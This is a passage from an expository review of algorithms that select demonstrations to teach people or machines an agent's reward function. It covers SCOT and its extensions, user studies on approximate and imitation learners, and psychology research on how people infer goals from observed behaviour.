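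In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) used this idea to build the first teaching algorithm for step-by-step tasks. Earlier research on algorithmic teaching had dealt only with classification. Their program draws many random weights and counts how many are compatible with the demonstrations so far. It then adds the demonstration that eliminates the most weights, and repeats. This is a greedy algorithm because it makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead.

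Greedy selection works well here because demonstrations have diminishing returns. A demonstration never eliminates more weights late in a lesson than it would have at the start. Under this condition, a theorem from the 1970s guarantees that greedy selection eliminates at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many weights as the best possible set of the same size.

Cakmak and Lopes tested the program on two maps, with two tasks on each. In one task, dark grey ground had a larger penalty than light grey ground, and the agent could reach its goal by a short dark route or a long light one. The program chose a single demonstration, starting where the long route was only slightly better. Starting closer to the long route would also have shown the agent taking it, but would have revealed less about how bad the dark ground was. In another task, the agent went to the nearer of two equally good goals. A single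 trajectory was not enough to show that the goals were equally good, because the agent might have been avoiding the other one.

The learner was a program that used inverse reinforcement learning. When demonstrations started from random positions, it needed about 16 times as many on the first map, and 8 times as many on the second, as when the teaching algorithm chose them. These are large differences, although both maps were small and had only three features.

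Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people to choose demonstrations for a machine learner. Of the 40 who received no advice on how to teach, 5 chose an optimal set. The other 40 read a short explanation that an informative path starts where other paths would also be reasonable, so that the agent's choice reveals something, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. In the task with the light and dark ground, the learner's average remaining uncertainty was 0.54 without the advice, 0.30 with it, and 0.0006 when the program chose the demonstrations. According to the results table, the advice made a statistically significant difference only in this task, out of four, although the paper's text names a different one.

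People's intuition is therefore not a reliable way to pick informative demonstrations, and it makes sense to let an algorithm choose them. But the participants acted as teachers, so the experiment does not show whether people can learn from the demonstrations the algorithm chooses.

### When the remaining area misleads

Brown and Niekum found that measuring the remaining space can end a lesson too early when the agent has two equally good options. Suppose the delivery robot can cross two patches of mud or take six extra actions to go round them, and loses 6 either way. If the teacher shows both routes, the learner can conclude that a patch of mud is at least as bad as three actions and at most as bad as three actions, so the penalty must be exactly 3.

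This is correct, but the remaining weights lie on a curve across the sphere. Because a curve has no area, the algorithm measures zero uncertainty and stops, even if the learner has seen nothing about recharging.

The designer also has to choose how small the area must be, and the right threshold differs from task to task. Estimating the area by random sampling becomes unreliable when there are many features, because almost none of the sampled weights satisfy all the bounds.

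Brown and Niekum count bounds instead of measuring the space. The behaviour equivalence class of the agent's policy has a finite number of edges when the task has a finite number of states. If the demonstrations together supply every edge, the learner is left with exactly the reward functions that produce the agent's policy. Any of these gives the learner zero loss, apart from a degenerate one that rewards everything equally.

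Choosing the demonstrations is then a case of set cover, a standard problem in computer science. Given a list of items and a collection of sets that each contain some of them, the aim is to choose as few sets as possible that together include every item. Here the items are the bounds and the sets are the demonstrations.

### Three deliveries instead of four

The four bounds on mud and recharging make a small set cover problem. Suppose the teacher can choose from five deliveries. Four are in the table above, and each supplies one bound. In the fifth, which is longer, the robot first goes around a patch of mud, adding two actions, and later visits a charger, adding two more.

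The learner can infer two bounds from the long delivery by comparing it with two alternatives. The robot could have driven through the mud and still recharged, so mud must be at least as bad as two actions. It could also have gone round the mud and skipped the charger, so recharging must be worth at least two actions.

A greedy algorithm starts with the long delivery because it is the only one that covers more than one bound. This leaves the two upper bounds, which each need their own demonstration, so three deliveries cover all four bounds.

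| Delivery | Bounds it adds | Share of the sphere left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Actions carry a penalty | 50% |
| Goes round one patch and later visits a charger, adding 2 actions each time | Mud at least 2 actions, recharging at least 2 actions | 2.3% |
| Crosses one patch instead of adding 4 actions | Mud at most 4 actions | 0.8% |
| Passes up a charger that would add 4 actions | Recharging at most 4 actions | 0.4% |

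The short deliveries that show the two lower bounds separately are now redundant for an ideal learner. A person might still find them easier to follow than a single delivery that shows both bounds, but the algorithm does not account for this.

From the three deliveries, a learner can predict every choice that involves one patch of mud or one charger, but not choices that involve both. Suppose two routes are equally short, but one is clear and the other passes through mud and then a charger. The robot takes the muddy route because it gains 3.5 from recharging and loses only 3 from the mud. The learner could still believe that mud is as bad as 3.8 actions and that recharging is worth only 2.2, and would then expect the robot to take the clear route. If such layouts can occur, the policy's equivalence class has another edge, and the teacher needs a fourth demonstration to show that recharging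 outweighs mud, which would eliminate half of the remaining area.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum call their algorithm Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT). It takes a task and the agent's reward function, and works as follows.

1. Compute the agent's optimal policy, and for every state and action, the features the agent would collect by taking that action and then following the policy.
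2. Compare the best action in each state with every alternative. Each comparison gives one bound, and together the bounds define the policy's behaviour equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant bounds. If mud is at least as bad as two actions, there is no need to record separately that it is at least as bad as one. The algorithm tests each bound with linear programming, a method for finding the largest value of a weighted sum under linear limits. If the other bounds already imply it, the algorithm discards it.
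4. Generate a candidate demonstration from every possible starting state and work out which bounds it supplies.
5. Select the candidate that supplies the most bounds still missing. Repeat until none are missing.

On the six-by-six delivery grid, which has 144 states and six actions, step 2 makes roughly 720 comparisons, and most of the resulting bounds are redundant. The algorithm saves the most computation by never simulating the learner. It finds the agent's policy once and then only crosses bounds off a list.

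The algorithm always finishes, because showing the best action in every state would supply every bound. Brown and Niekum also prove that it is a "(1 − 1/e)-approximation" to the best lesson. This result uses the same theorem as for Cakmak and Lopes: after any number of demonstrations, the greedy algorithm has supplied at least 63% of the bounds that the best selection of that size could supply. The general guarantee on the length of a complete lesson is looser, and it weakens slowly as the number of bounds grows. Brown and Niekum's proof applies to three common forms of inverse reinforcement learning, provided the learner treats the demonstrations as free of errors.

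Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with random selection and with Cakmak and Lopes's method, which used up to ten million random samples to estimate the remaining space. They ran the test on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state with the agent's action. A learning program inferred the weights from the demonstrations and used those weights to plan a policy.

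| Method | State–action pairs shown | Wrong actions by the learner | Average loss | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining space, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 seconds |
| Remaining space, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 second |
| SCOT without removing redundant bounds | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 seconds |
| Random selection | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | None |

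The older method gave short lessons because it stopped too early, even with nearly three hours of computing. Removing redundant bounds cut SCOT's lessons to about a quarter of their length, with almost no effect on the learner's performance.

Random selection is the fairest comparison, since its lessons were about as long as SCOT's. The learner chose the wrong action one time in ten after random examples and less than one time in a hundred after SCOT's. However, the difference in reward was small. Random examples already brought the average loss down to 0.015, so most of the remaining mistakes must have been in states where the wrong action was almost as good as the right one. Whether careful selection is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the user needs to predict the agent's exact movements or only to avoid surprises with serious consequences.

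### Learners who know that someone is teaching them

SCOT assumes that the learner treats each demonstration as something the agent happened to do. A learner who knows that a teacher picked the demonstration can infer more. Suppose a worker sees the robot go two actions out of its way to avoid mud. If the robot would have gone ten actions out of its way, a good teacher would have shown that instead. The worker can guess that mud is not much worse than a few extra actions, although the demonstration itself sets no upper limit on how bad mud is.

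Brown and Niekum built a learning program that accounts for how a teacher chooses demonstrations. For each candidate reward function, the program uses SCOT to work out which demonstrations a teacher would have chosen, and compares their informativeness with that of the demonstrations it received. The closer the match, the higher the probability it assigns to that reward function. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned more from each of SCOT's demonstrations than a program that did not account for the teacher's intentions.

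This could shorten lessons for people, who often know that they are being taught, but it could also mislead them. If a worker assumes that a teacher has chosen the most informative examples when the robot is only doing its usual work, the worker will see it take a detour and wrongly conclude that it would not take a longer one.

### Adapting the algorithm to a fixed budget

A complete cover may contain more demonstrations than a person will watch, or fewer than the designer has time to show. Lage and colleagues stopped SCOT when it reached the limit on demonstrations, and added random trajectories when it finished below the limit. The random trajectories add no information for an ideal learner, since the selected ones already supply every bound.

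Lee and colleagues questioned whether people learn like this ideal learner. SCOT favours demonstrations in which two options are almost equally good, because these give the tightest bounds, and it assumes that the learner grasps each one at once. Lee and colleagues suspected that the most informative demonstrations are also the hardest to learn from. They kept SCOT's selection and, when there was room for more demonstrations, added easier ones, chosen by the area each one leaves on the sphere.

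They also used the measure to set tests. A person can predict a route with only a rough idea of the robot's priorities if a wide range of weights would produce it, but has to know those priorities precisely if only a narrow range would. In two online studies, people did worse and felt less confident on routes that were difficult by this measure. This is evidence that the geometry partly reflects how hard people find the predictions, even if they do not calculate bounds.

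Later work has kept the framework. Lee and colleagues treat each bound as a "knowledge component", a unit that a person can learn and be tested on. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same units for a robot vacuum. One unit might be how much further the robot will travel to keep its distance from the furniture.

### Other kinds of feedback and several environments

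Other kinds of feedback besides demonstrations can also provide bounds. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to three of them. Its learners are machines, and the teacher represents a person who wants a robot to adopt a certain objective. The mathematics would be the same if the robot's program were teaching a person.

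In a comparison, the teacher shows two trajectories and indicates which is better. In a correction, the teacher improves a trajectory the robot has tried. In an emergency stop, the teacher halts the robot, which implies that standing still from that point on is better than continuing. If the teacher makes no mistakes, all three give the same kind of inequality as a demonstration, in which the weighted features of the better trajectory add up to at least as much as those of the worse one.

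A comparison can involve two routes that the robot would never take. Suppose the robot faces a patch of mud and the best detour adds two actions. A demonstration on this grid shows the robot taking the detour, which means that mud is at least as bad as two extra actions. The teacher could add that crossing the mud would still be better than a route with four extra actions, which means that mud is less bad than four. No demonstration on this grid could show that upper limit, because the robot would always take the shorter detour.

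With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest range of possible weights, which Larian and colleagues prove for all but degenerate environments. With little feedback, demonstrations narrow the range more, because a single demonstration sets the agent's action against every alternative at each step, while a comparison gives only one bound on the weights. On a small grid with two features, demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every amount from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, and comparisons came close only at around 15. This favours demonstrations for a person with limited patience, provided that the person considers all the alternatives that the calculation assumes.

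Larian and colleagues also prove that one environment may not be enough, however much feedback the teacher gives. If two features never vary independently in that environment, the learner cannot separate their weights. For example, no kind of feedback on a delivery grid without a charger can show the learner what recharging is worth, so the teacher has to use a grid that has one.

Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), therefore works in two stages. In the first, it lists every bound that the available environments could supply and greedily selects a few environments that together supply them all. In the second, it greedily selects pieces of feedback from those environments. It prioritizes using few environments over using little feedback.

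Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 grids with different layouts but the same reward function, and on 50 grids in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering lava. They kept ten grids of each kind out of the lesson to test whether the learner could handle new layouts. A learning program taught by HSCOT had zero regret on the new grids of the first kind and close to zero on the lava grids. A program given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback had higher regret in every case and received only a small fraction of the possible bounds.

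HSCOT used slightly fewer environments than random selection. With demonstrations, it averaged 4.3 environments against 5.2 for random selection on the plain grids, and 5.5 against 7.1 on the lava grids. Emergency stops were the least efficient type of feedback on the lava grids, requiring 12 environments. Random selection was the only baseline, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing the right environments from that of choosing the right feedback within them.

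Using several environments is less new in teaching people than in teaching machines. Lee and colleagues had been drawing demonstrations from many different delivery grids since 2021. HSCOT adds a reason to keep the number of grids small and a method for doing so. A program reads a new layout instantly, but a person has to find the mud, the charger and the destination before they can understand the robot's first move.

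## Do people infer an objective from what they watch?

Set Cover Optimal Teaching is designed for a learner who does inverse reinforcement learning without error. People might instead infer the agent's objective only roughly, or predict its actions without thinking about an objective at all. Experiments with a simulated car and a simulated medical program found signs of both.

### One example for a perfect learner

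Huang and colleagues tested what happens when a teaching program assumes a perfect learner. Their simulated car trades off distance from other cars, acceleration, changes in speed, turning and progress towards its goal. The program could show the car in any of 21,216 highway situations, each with three lanes and one other vehicle. When it assumed a perfect learner, the program calculated that one situation was enough.

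The mathematics behind this is sound. A car can brake slightly earlier or later, or leave slightly more room. In the situation the program chose, every other candidate reward function would have produced a slightly different trajectory, so a learner who could measure the trajectory exactly could rule them all out. The delivery robot, by contrast, moves in whole cells, so many different weights produce the same route and even a perfect learner needs several demonstrations.

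A passenger cannot measure a car's trajectory exactly, or work out when the car would have braked if its objective had different weights. A passenger who sees the car brake will therefore not notice that it did so a fraction of a second earlier than it would have with those weights.

### Learners who infer approximately

Huang and colleagues replaced the perfect learner with one who has some initial beliefs about the agent's weights and revises them after each demonstration by Bayes' rule:

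P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

Here w is a candidate set of weights, P(w) is how likely the learner thinks w is before the lesson, and ξ₁ to ξₙ are the trajectories in the lesson. P(ξ | w) measures how well a trajectory ξ fits w. For a perfect learner, it is 1 if no other trajectory would score higher under w, and 0 otherwise.

An approximate learner instead compares ξ with ξ_w, the trajectory that the agent would have chosen if its weights were w. The learner can use the distance d between the two in either of two ways:

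- Elimination: P(ξ | w) ∝ 1 if d(ξ_w, ξ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise
- Down-weighting: P(ξ | w) ∝ e^(−λ·d(ξ_w, ξ))

With elimination, the learner keeps every candidate objective whose best trajectory is within a tolerance τ of the one shown. With down-weighting, a candidate becomes less likely the further its best trajectory is from the one shown, at a rate set by λ, but never becomes impossible. Huang and colleagues combined these two approaches with three measures of distance.

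| Distance | How the program calculates it | The learner it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | w · μ(ξ_w) − w · μ(ξ) | Cannot tell the best trajectory from one that scores almost as well |
| Path | The average gap between the two trajectories at each moment | Cannot tell apart trajectories that look alike |
| Strategy | Zero if both trajectories use the same manoeuvre, infinite if not | Notices only the manoeuvre, such as merging in front or behind |

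With the strategy distance, elimination and down-weighting give the same result, which leaves five different learner models. The perfect learner is elimination by reward with a tolerance of zero. Down-weighting by reward has the same formula as maximum entropy IRL, a standard method for machines that learn from people, but here the formula allows for mistakes by the person watching rather than the person giving the demonstration.

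The delivery robot example shows how much the learner model matters. Suppose again that a worker thinks the penalty for mud is equally likely to be one, three or five actions, and that it is actually three. In the first demonstration, the robot goes round a patch, adding two actions. If the penalty were one, driving through would have scored only 1 better than the detour, so a worker who overlooks differences of up to 1.5 cannot rule out a penalty of one. In the second demonstration, the robot drives through a patch to avoid a detour of four actions. If the penalty were five, the detour would have scored only 1 better, so the same worker cannot rule out five either.

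A teacher can make the differences larger by using three patches in a row. The robot goes round them if this adds eight actions, and drives through if it adds ten. If the penalty were one, driving through would beat the eight-action detour by 5. If it were five, the ten-action detour would beat driving through by 5. The table shows the probability that each kind of learner finally assigns to the true penalty.

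| Lesson | Perfect learner | Elimination, τ = 1.5 | Down-weighting, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch: round when it adds 2 actions, through when it adds 4 | 100% | 33% | 58% |
| The same two demonstrations, each shown twice | 100% | 33% | 79% |
| Three patches: round when it adds 8 actions, through when it adds 10 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A teacher that assumes a perfect learner would rate all three lessons equally, so it could choose the first, which teaches the tolerant learner nothing.

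### Choosing examples for an approximate learner

The teacher looks for the environments that make the learner most confident in the true weights w\*:

choose E₁, …, Eₙ to maximise P(w\* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

where ξᵢ is the agent's own trajectory in environment Eᵢ. Huang and colleagues' program estimates this probability from a sample of candidate weights. It adds one environment at a time, always the one that raises the probability most, and stops after ten or when no further environment helps. For elimination, demonstrations have the same diminishing returns as in Cakmak and Lopes's method, so the greedy choice is close to the best possible if the learner initially considers all candidates equally likely.

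The program also needs values for τ and λ. Huang and colleagues tried powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000 and kept the value that led the program to select the most examples, as long as the examples after the first raised the learner's confidence by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people are teachable but imprecise, and so should benefit from several examples. This is plausible, but they did not measure τ or λ in people, so the tolerance in the model is an assumption.

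The first tests of the lessons used simulated learners. A perfect learner identified the true weights from any of the lessons, including one made of random situations, but the approximate learners learned very little from the random lesson. Lessons designed for a learner who compares paths also worked fairly well for the other kinds of learner, so they are a sensible choice when the teacher does not know how people compare trajectories.

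### The driving study

Huang and colleagues then recruited 191 people online and excluded 30 who could not say afterwards what the car's two possible goals were. Each of the remaining 161 had seen one of six lessons. There was one lesson for each of the five approximate learners, and the sixth was the single example for the perfect learner.

The test had six new situations. In two, the car had to merge next to another vehicle, in two it was behind a vehicle in its own lane, and in two another vehicle was following it closely. In each situation, participants saw four trajectories, two for each manoeuvre, picked the one that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating if the answer was right and minus that rating if it was wrong.

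People scored highest after the lesson designed for a learner who compares paths and eliminates candidate objectives, and they scored higher than people who saw the single example (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the perfect-learner model. Lessons based on reward distance had the lowest scores of the three types, but the overall effect of the distance measure was not significant (p = 0.07). Whether the model eliminated candidates or down-weighted them made no difference.

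Path distance may work best partly because people judge a car by how its movements look. They may not know how a trajectory would score under other weights, but they can see whether the car pulls in close behind another vehicle or leaves a wide gap. The strategy distance treats these two cases as the same, although they could give a passenger very different impressions of the car.

Lesson length had almost no correlation with scores (r = 0.03). But each group saw a different selection of situations as well as a different number, so this correlation cannot show whether adding examples to a given lesson would help. It does suggest that people gain little from extra examples if the teacher chooses them badly.

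Comparing the lessons with no teaching at all is a more demanding test. Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them eight random situations, as if they had ridden in the car for a while. They generated 1,000 random lessons and used the one of median informativeness, to avoid an unusually good or bad selection. People taught with the best approximate model did better than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). People given the lesson for a perfect learner seemed to do worse than those given the random one.

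### Showing both manoeuvres

The answers to individual questions showed that much of the variation depended on which manoeuvres people had seen. People did well on questions about a manoeuvre if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre in that kind of situation, they did worse than if they had seen neither. People who had only seen the car merge in front of another vehicle tended to think it would always do so.

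To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the examples of the tested manoeuvre in each lesson. If there were none, they used the number of examples of the opposite manoeuvre as a negative score. The scores correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83). They devised this scoring method after seeing the data, so the correlation needed a test with new participants.

For that test they changed what the program maximises:

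P(w\* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + λ × (number of different manoeuvres shown)

In this formula, λ stays at 0 while further examples still make the learner noticeably more confident in the true weights. It then changes to 1 so that the program adds examples of the missing manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, the program picks the example that is most informative for the approximate learner.

The researchers tested two lessons that covered every manoeuvre, one based on the best learner model and one with a random example of each. They recruited 63 people and kept 53. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

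| Lesson | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best approximate model | Perfect-learner model | 0.025 |
| Best approximate model | Random situations | 0.23 |
| Random example of every manoeuvre | Random situations | 0.159 |
| Best approximate model, covering every manoeuvre | Random situations | 0.049 |

Only the combination of a learner model and full coverage was significantly better than random situations, and the result was barely significant. With four comparisons, a common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither of the two significant results comes close. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over random situations is significant only before correcting for multiple comparisons. The comparison with the perfect-learner model is even less certain than its p-value suggests, because they picked the best of five models before making it.

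The evidence for coverage on its own is also unclear. The paper reports F = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but an F of that size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18. The reported p-value would be right if 1.82 were a t statistic.

The test also favoured lessons that covered all six manoeuvres, because it had one question on each. This is fair if passengers will meet all six on the road, but the advantage would be smaller for someone who mostly meets one or two. The study gives good reason to doubt the perfect-learner model and some reason to show both sides of each choice, but it does not establish how much a passenger gains from careful teaching.

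Inverse reinforcement learning alone doesn't easily explain why people tended to expect the manoeuvre they had seen. A person who inferred that the car's objective allowed it to drive close to others would still expect it to brake if there was no room to merge in front. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may first predict the manoeuvre, which requires an example of each type, and then predict the details of the trajectory. People may also learn the car's policy directly, without inferring its objective.

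### Predicting from similar situations

Lage and colleagues built a teacher for imitation learners, who expect the agent to do what it did in similar states. The learner model, a Gaussian random field, links every pair of states by their similarity and favours predictions that give similar states the same action:

P(predictions) ∝ exp(−½ Σ v(s, s′)(a − a′)²)

The sum runs over pairs of states s and s′, and v is their similarity. For each possible action, a is 1 if the agent takes it in state s and 0 if not, and a′ is the same for s′. If two very similar states have different actions, the sum grows and the probability falls. In effect, the learner predicts the action in an unseen state by averaging over the other states, weighted by similarity.

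To build a summary for this learner, the program adds one state at a time, along with the agent's action in that state. At each step, it picks the state that leaves the learner with the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states. For the IRL learner, Lage and colleagues used their fixed-length version of Set Cover Optimal Teaching.

The two programs select examples by different criteria. An IRL summary of the delivery robot might show it driving through a wide patch of mud, because the robot's options there are almost equally good. An imitation learner who sees the same demonstration may expect the robot to drive through mud in general. A more typical encounter with mud would be a better example for that learner.

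Lage and colleagues compared the programs on three tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a nine-by-nine grid of coloured squares, where each of the five colours has its own reward, from −100 to 100. The second is a small version of Pac-Man with one food pellet and one ghost. In the third, an agent treats a simulated HIV patient by turning each of two drugs on or off, based on six measurements such as blood counts.

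Simulated learners nearly always did best with a summary made for their own way of learning. The table shows how often they correctly predicted the agent's action in states outside the summary, using the summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people.

| Task | Summary made for | Imitation learner | IRL learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Coloured grid | IRL | 24% | 91% |
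| HIV treatment | Imitation | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | IRL | 76% | 91% |

On the grid, learners given a summary made for the wrong kind of learner did little better than guessing among the five actions, which would be right 20% of the time. The mismatch did less harm in the HIV task, at least for the imitation learner. In Pac-Man, an IRL learner did about as well with the imitation summary as with the IRL summary.

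In earlier simulations on the same three tasks, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (*Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, 2019) looked for summaries that would work for both kinds of learner. They found none for the grid, but for Pac-Man and HIV treatment, some summaries worked much better than others when the learner was not the kind they were made for. IRL summaries made of two- or three-step trajectories worked better for imitation learners than those made of four-step trajectories. This is likely because, for the same total number of states, shorter trajectories show the agent in more separate situations. A designer who does not know how users will learn could therefore use many short clips instead of a few long ones.

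### What people did with the summaries

Lage and colleagues then gave the grid and HIV summaries to 147 people online. Each person saw one summary, made for either imitation or IRL, which stayed on screen while they predicted the agent's action in nine other states. Afterwards they described how they made their predictions. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so that medical knowledge would not help.

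In the HIV task, 78% of participants described a form of imitation. One chose "based on the similarity of the blood tests levels" to those in the summary. Only one of 72 described anything like inferring an objective. People who saw the imitation summary were right 45% of the time, against 33% for those who saw the IRL summary (p < 0.001). Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The results were different for the grid, where 20 of the 73 people in the analysis described inferring an objective, such as reaching a blue square, and 11 described imitation. The other 42 answers were too vague to classify. Accuracy was almost the same with both summaries, at 38% for imitation and 37% for IRL. Guessing would give 20%.

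The 20 people who described an objective were right 66% of the time, and the 11 who described imitation were right 27% of the time. This suggests that the grid is easier to understand in terms of goals, but it does not show that thinking about goals caused the higher accuracy. People who understood the agent better may also have been better able to describe its objective.

The 20 people also did equally well with either summary, which the simulations did not predict. On the test questions, a simulated IRL learner scored 100% with the IRL summary and 22% with the imitation summary. People could apparently work out the objective from examples that were of little use to the simulated learner. They could see the whole grid with the agent's moves drawn on it as arrows, and may have assumed that the agent had a simple goal such as reaching one colour, an assumption the simulated learner did not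 include.

The clear result in the HIV task also calls for some caution, because Lage and colleagues chose test questions on which a mismatched summary would do especially badly. A simulated imitation learner lost 13 percentage points by using the IRL summary across all unseen states, but 34 on the test questions. The advantage for people might therefore be smaller with ordinary questions. The summaries also looked different. The imitation summary showed twelve separate states, while the IRL summary showed short sequences of three states. People may have benefited from the greater variety of examples in the imitation summary, whether or not they were imitating.

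In both tasks, people were less accurate than simulated learners given a suitable summary, partly because they paid attention to the wrong things. Some thought the agent on the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts. Both learner models assume that the person uses the same features as the program, so neither can predict these mistakes.

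### Reading goals from movement

Psychologists have stronger evidence that people infer goals from behaviour, at least in simple settings. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe how an observer could do this with the same rule that Huang and colleagues later used, but with goals in place of weights:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

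The observer assumes that the agent usually takes an efficient route to its goal but sometimes makes a less efficient move. The observer therefore considers a goal more likely after seeing moves that would be an efficient way to reach it.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched an animated alien move through a maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely it was to be heading for each one. The maze had either a solid wall or a wall with a gap. If the alien went round a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached sooner through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same movement did not make that goal seem less likely. People were comparing the alien's route with one it had not taken. A demonstration of the delivery robot sets a bound on the penalty for mud through the same kind of comparison.

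The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97, but a simple rule that uses only the alien's latest move reached 0.96, because the alien usually moved fairly directly towards its goal. The model and the rule differed mainly when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier route was not, and in those cases people's answers agreed with the model's.

The third experiment was closer to machine teaching. In it, 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal from up to four starting points, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the alien kept passing through the same spot, even when this meant a long detour, people expected it to do so again. They were less likely to see a purpose in a detour if an obstacle could explain it. The predictions of a model that could infer an intermediate goal had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings. The correlation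 was −0.03 for a model that allowed only a final goal and 0.54 for the simple rule, adapted for this task.

These results show that people can infer a goal from a few examples and use it to predict a new route. But Baker and colleagues told participants that the aliens were intelligent, and the maze stayed the same between the examples and the prediction. The participants also had to identify a place rather than a trade-off, and a worker who knows that a robot is heading for the loading dock still does not know how far it will detour to avoid mud.

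*The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum, 2015) addresses trade-offs more directly. It proposes that people explain an action by weighing what the agent gains against what it gives up, and infer both at once. The paper's model fitted people's judgements better than one that inferred only goals. This is encouraging for teaching rewards such as the delivery robot's, which combine a penalty for mud with a benefit from recharging.

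People may also draw conclusions that a teaching algorithm does not account for. In the first maze experiment, the best-fitting model was one in which the alien could change its goal. When it turned away from its apparent goal, people quickly decided that it now had a different one. Similarly, a worker who sees the delivery robot go round one patch of mud and drive through another might conclude that its priorities have changed. The algorithm is based on the assumption that the worker will treat those priorities as constant and infer an upper and a lower limit on the penalty for mud.

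A person can also explain an action by what the agent knows. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models how observers infer an agent's beliefs, desires and perceptions together from how it moves. If the robot passes up a charger, an observer might think that recharging was not worth the detour or that the robot had not detected the charger. Only the first explanation gives the observer information about the reward function. A teacher can rule out the second by saying at the start that the robot knows the whole map.

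### What learners assume about the teacher

Like Brown and Niekum's learning program, people draw conclusions from the fact that someone chose the examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching with two linked equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is what the teacher wants to convey and d is the set of examples. The teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to h, and a larger α makes this preference stronger. The learner judges each possible h by how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose d to convey it. Each equation depends on the other, so the solution is a pair of mutually consistent strategies.

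The equations show how much a learner can gain by considering the teacher's choice of example. Suppose the penalty for mud may again be one, three or five, and the teacher can show the robot facing either a two-action or a four-action detour. If a worker sees the robot take the two-action detour, three and five are equally likely from the robot's action alone. But a teacher who wanted to convey five would have done better to show the four-action detour. With α = 1, a worker who takes this into account assigns a probability of 67% to a penalty of three, instead of 50%.

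Shafto and colleagues tested their account by having 73 students play a game about rectangles. In the teacher's role, students saw a rectangle and marked points to help someone else find it. They strongly preferred the corners for points inside the rectangle and put almost all points outside it close to the edge.

Students acting as learners saw labelled points and drew the rectangle they thought was correct. When they believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside it, they tended to draw the rectangle with those points in its corners. Students who had picked the points themselves did not. This second group had no teacher but had also chosen where to look, so the lack of a teacher may not fully explain the difference. Still, the learners' guesses closely matched what people do when they teach.

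This kind of reasoning could explain part of what happened in the driving study. If passengers think a teacher has selected representative examples, and all of them show the car merging in front, they have some reason to conclude it never merges behind. Leaving out a manoeuvre would then mislead them. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and people who imitate the examples would make the same mistake without thinking about the teacher.

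### When the IRL assumption holds

People seem most likely to infer an objective when they can see the alternatives and easily work out where each would lead. They can do this with mazes and with the delivery robot, which they can watch passing up a shorter route. It is much harder with a patient whose six blood measurements respond to two drugs in ways the observer doesn't know. Lage and colleagues expected the complexity of the HIV task to make IRL harder, and also suggest that familiarity matters. Their two tasks differed in complexity, familiarity and on-screen appearance, so the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

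Even in a suitable task, not everyone will infer an objective. Only 27% of participants clearly did so on the coloured grid, although most participants in a 2025 thesis explained their answers in terms of rewards and costs. It is therefore reasonable to assume that people will infer an objective when they watch a robot move through a visible space. The assumption is uncertain for a car in traffic, and poor when people without medical training watch a program recommend drugs.

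Showing the agent choose one option in one situation and the other option in another is useful whether people learn by IRL or by imitation. An IRL learner gets an upper and a lower limit on a weight, and an imitation learner gets an example to copy for each kind of situation. With the delivery robot, the teacher could show it going round a single patch of mud and driving through a barrier two patches wide, where the detour adds four actions.

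The two kinds of learner would still disagree about a barrier that is just as wide but three patches deep. An imitation learner may expect the robot to drive through, as it did before. An IRL learner knows that each patch is at least as bad as two actions, so crossing three must be worse than a four-action detour. This learner correctly expects the robot to go round.

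## Do simpler rules for picking examples work as well?

A teaching algorithm needs a model of the learner, and the available models describe people only roughly. Some researchers pick examples without a learner model. They show the moments when a wrong action would do the most damage, which they find using numbers the agent has already computed.

### The importance score

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning keep an action value, Q(s, a), for every action a in a state s. This is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by the gap between the best and the worst of these values:

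I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The score is the most reward the agent could lose through a single wrong action. A highway exit scores high because missing it can cause a long delay, while a choice between two city turns that lead to similar arrival times scores low.

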